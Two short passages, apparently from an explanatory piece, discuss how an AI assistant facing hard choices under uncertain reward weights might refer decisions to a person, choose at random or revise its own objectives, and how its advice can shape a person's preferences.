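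The agent could then refer the choice to the person, pick at random or try to resolve it. Wang thinks people resolve hard choices by deliberating until they come to prefer one option, which can change what they care about. An AI that did the same would have to change its own objectives, and Wang is unsure whether the benefits would justify the risk. Referring the choice to the person keeps them in control but isn't always practical, for instance when a car has to react in a fraction of a second.

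The range of acceptable weights also determines which decisions the assistant refers to the person. If both reward functions put a weight between 0.65 and 0.7 on helpfulness, the assistant should choose the plan under both, so it never asks. A wider range leads to more questions, including some that the person would rather not answer. Someone facing a hard choice is also likely to ask the assistant for advice. Since they have no settled preference yet, that advice may determine the preference they form.
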